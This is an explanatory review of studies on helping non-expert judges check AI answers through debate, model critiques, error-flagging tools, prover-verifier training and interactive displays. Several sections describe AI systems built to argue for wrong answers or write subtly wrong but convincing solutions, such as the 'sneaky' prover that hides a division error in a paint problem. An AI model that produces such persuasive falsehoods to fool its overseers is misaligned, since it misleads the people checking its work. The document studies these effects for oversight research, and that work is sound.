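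## Helping lay judges with opposing arguments, critiques and clearer solutions

Instead of hiring specialists, researchers have tried to reduce lay judges' mistakes by making the reasoning easier to judge. They have added an opponent who contests the answer, had a model point out flaws, and trained the model to write solutions that people can check more easily.

### Opposing arguments with a time limit

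In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems debate a question while a person decides which is right. They assumed that a convincing lie is harder to produce than to refute. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested a very short version of such a debate, with arguments written by people.

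The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued either for the right answer or for a tempting wrong one. They could write up to 500 characters per argument and support it with up to three extracts from the story. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times larger if that answer was wrong.

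In one question, judges had to decide what showed that a space pilot named Si was humble. The right answer was that he didn't realise people in an exclusive bar would see him as a celebrity. The wrong answer was his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer who defended the wrong answer quoted a genuine line about Si wanting a more tangible reward. Judges could therefore trust the quote, but they still had to decide whether it showed humility.

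The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a reading test. They had 90 seconds with each story, either alone, with extracts, or with both extracts and arguments. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had passed both of the researchers' tests for being tempting. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with extracts, and 71.7% with extracts and arguments. They were also most accurate on the other questions when they had extracts without arguments, so the arguments added no measurable benefit beyond that of the extracts.

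Of the 91 workers who answered a follow-up survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them misleading. Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, although right and wrong answers had arguments of similar length.

### Debate about a hidden story

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also used QuALITY but hid the stories from the judges. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which could read the story, argued for different answers over three rounds. In each round they wrote at the same time, after seeing the arguments from earlier rounds. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

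The researchers hired 30 judges through an annotation company and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Debates and consultancies had the same total word limit.

| What judges had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question and two possible answers | 60% |
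| A consultancy | 78% |
| A debate | 88% |

The 28-point gain over the first row combines the effect of debating with the effect of learning what is in the story. The 10-point gain over consultancy better measures what an opponent adds. Most errors in consultancy came when the model defended the wrong answer. Letting judges ask questions during a debate made no difference to their accuracy.

Judges could also tell fairly well when they were right. In debates without questions, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the items, and 94% of those verdicts were correct. When they chose the wrong answer, it was most often because the debater defending the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

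### Why the results differ

The two experiments differed in too many ways to attribute the gap in their results to any single difference, but the material judges could see probably mattered. Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the story themselves, which was a better source than the arguments, and were right about two-thirds of the time without help. Khan and colleagues' judges had only the arguments.

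Verified quotations may explain much of the improvement in the second experiment. Khan and colleagues warn that without them, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct. But the extracts in the first experiment were also genuine, and judges could click on them to see the context, so verification alone can't explain why only the second experiment found a benefit from arguments.

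Replies are another possible explanation. Parrish and colleagues' writers worked independently and never responded to each other, so no one challenged misleading uses of real quotations. With several rounds, an opponent can point these out. But Khan and colleagues cite a follow-up by Parrish's group that added a second turn and still found no benefit.

The debaters and judges also differed. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. Their models had also been trained to favour honesty, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers than writers with a financial incentive to do so. The judges had weeks of practice and averaged more than nine minutes on each verdict, while the Mechanical Turk workers had only 90 seconds. Parrish and colleagues found almost no difference between limits of 60 and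 120 seconds, but that doesn't show what effect nine minutes would have.

### Debates about unfamiliar facts

Many questions have no hidden text for a debater to quote. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. For example, one debater might claim that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights, and the other that the policy only supported exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 played both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

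The study had 507 Prolific participants across five experiments, who chose between the two claims before and after reading. The researchers wanted about half the participants in each condition to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

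This is weaker support for debate than it seems. With roughly 90 people in the debate condition, the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is not clearly better than guessing. Final accuracy after debate and after consultancy differed by 9 points, with a margin of error of about 15. People in the debate condition also started with lower accuracy, so they had more room to improve.

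Carro and colleagues report that voting produced the largest gains, with accuracy rising from 43.1% to 62.5% for a simple majority of a small group. But individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so voting added only about a point to final accuracy. Weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%. When groups discussed the question after the debate, their accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%.

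Debate may also help most when people already lean towards the truth. In Rahman and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's accuracy in judging COVID-19 claims by 15.2% among those with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% among sceptics, who were more often wrong at the start.

All these debates gave the judge two answers without indicating which one an AI system would normally give. In practice, a judge often sees the answer of a system that is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found it difficult to give such judges meaningful help in two studies of human oversight. Studies of such help need to report detected errors and false alarms separately, because a judge could reach high accuracy just by accepting every answer.

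### Criticisms written by a model

A critique points out possible flaws without arguing for another answer. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) compared paid labellers who saw a model's critiques of text summaries with labellers who worked unaided. The assisted labellers reported more flaws at every level of severity and gave the summaries lower ratings. They took about as long as the others, apart from the time spent writing the extra criticisms.

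Labellers who had help reported more flaws in summaries, including serious ones, though the largest increase was in minor flaws. The help mostly led them to notice omissions, and had a smaller effect on how many inaccuracies they found. This is encouraging because people judging mathematical and moral reasoning often missed omissions.

Assisted labellers took most of the criticisms they submitted from the model, and edited only 15.3% of those. They took about as many from the model as unaided labellers found in total, so they must have contributed fewer of their own than unaided labellers did, perhaps because the model had already found the same flaws or because they searched less.

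These results measure how many criticisms labellers made, not whether they judged correctly. The count rises even when a labeller adopts a false criticism or makes a trivial one. The model was also trained on criticisms from the same pool of labellers, so it may have been especially good at raising points they would accept.

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) measured false criticisms directly. Their tool, ReasonDiag, splits a reasoning trace into sentences and identifies the earlier sentences each one depends on. It searches the web to check facts and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. The researchers compared its flags with human labels for 1,171 checkable sentences from 13 traces.

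| Method | Share of wrong sentences flagged | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 80% | 31% |
| GPT-5 with a simple instruction to find errors | 66% | 43% |

Suppose a trace has 100 checkable sentences and 10 are wrong. At its average rates, ReasonDiag would flag about 26 sentences, 8 of them wrong and 18 sound. A reader who checked each flag carefully would find most of the errors while reading much less, but one who believed every flag would reject a fifth of the sound sentences.

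The researchers accepted more false flags in order to miss fewer errors. The tool flags a fact if it finds no sources or conflicting ones, and it flags a conclusion if the stated premises leave even a small gap, which many readers would not count as an error. One mistaken flag can also lead to others, because the tool may then flag sentences that depend on the flagged one. These later flags made up 44% of the false flags.

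### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can train the model to write a clearer solution instead of adding criticism to a confusing one. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school word problems from GSM8K in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024).

Their method uses a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the researchers first train the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They then train the prover to play two roles. The helpful role is to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky role is to write wrong ones that it accepts. The next verifier trains on solutions from both roles and must learn to reject the kinds of wrong solutions that the last one accepted.

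Let *V′* be the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at the problem. The prover's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The helpful prover is meant to give right answers and the sneaky prover wrong ones. The helpful prover therefore gains most from a right solution that the verifier finds unusually convincing. It loses reward for a convincing wrong solution or an unconvincing right one.

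In later rounds, the sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. One problem involves painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. The sneaky solution sets up the right division but gives the result as 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then rounds up to four gallons instead of three, and every later step follows from that mistake.

To find out whether solutions that suited the verifier also suited people, the researchers had 75 contractors judge solutions within 45 seconds each. Half of the solutions were right. The researchers excluded four contractors who did no better than chance and collected almost 16,000 verdicts. They present the contractors' accuracy in graphs, which show the following pattern:

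| Model | Share of problems it solved | How accurately people judged its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Lowest | High |
| Trained only for right answers | Highest | Clearly lower |
| Trained with the verifier, helpful role | In between | About as high as before training |

Training only for right answers made the solutions longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Training with the verifier avoided this, but people were no more accurate at judging the final solutions than those from the original model. The method therefore improved the model's mathematics without making its solutions less clear, but the model gained less accuracy than it could have, a shortfall Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest that it might shrink if one model solved the problem in its own way and another rewrote the solution for readers.

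The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten judges who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

The method also needs problems with known answers. Like other outcome supervision, it can reward bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, and a contractor who rejected such a solution for its reasoning would count as mistaken.

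### Displays that let readers step through a solution

Developers can also leave the reasoning unchanged and display it differently. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary text with three interactive displays. All three interactive displays showed a summary of the problem beside the solution, gave each quantity its own colour and let readers move through the steps with buttons. One kept the solution as text, another turned it into simple code, and the third drew it as a diagram with lines between quantities.

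The judges were 125 undergraduates, each of whom saw ten solutions to GSM8K problems in one format. They said whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Wrong step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected every solution would have given 90% correct verdicts, more than any group achieved. A display could therefore raise the first column just by making students more suspicious. The second column is better evidence, because students can't identify which of four to seven steps is wrong just by being suspicious. The diagram raised the second column by 19 points, and students were no slower with it.

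The study can't show which feature helped because each display changed several things at once. It also provides little evidence about false alarms because each student saw only one sound solution. The paper reports exactly the same test statistic for overall differences in verdicts, error location and time, which is probably a mistake, although its separate comparisons between formats support the differences in verdicts and error location.

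ReasonDiag also has an interactive display, which draws lines from a wrong step to the later steps that depend on it. Chen and colleagues had 16 people from a university use it on two long traces. The participants rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but some found the many crossing lines confusing, and one said finding the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning". The researchers had no comparison group and did not report how often participants were right, so the study doesn't show whether the tool made people more accurate.

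### Models in place of human judges

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often test debate with a weaker model as the judge. Khan and colleagues' model judges showed the same pattern as their human judges but were less accurate. They were right 48% of the time when given only the question, 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate.

They also used model judges to test the effect of selecting arguments for persuasiveness. The judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters, because selection helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. If this also holds for people, training a model to win approval would be less risky when an opponent can reply, but the researchers did not repeat this test with human judges.

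In Carro and colleagues' study, models and people responded differently. The table shows model judges that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew the right answer, so they could learn little from the debate and might be persuaded to abandon that answer. The human participants started below 50%. Models that know the subject are therefore poor substitutes for non-expert people.

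Giving the model a false belief doesn't solve this problem. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold one, its accuracy was 13.1% before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. It may have been following its instructions rather than weighing the arguments. Rahman and colleagues' model judges, which had human-like personas, reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for people, so they could be useful as judges but did not reproduce people's mistakes.
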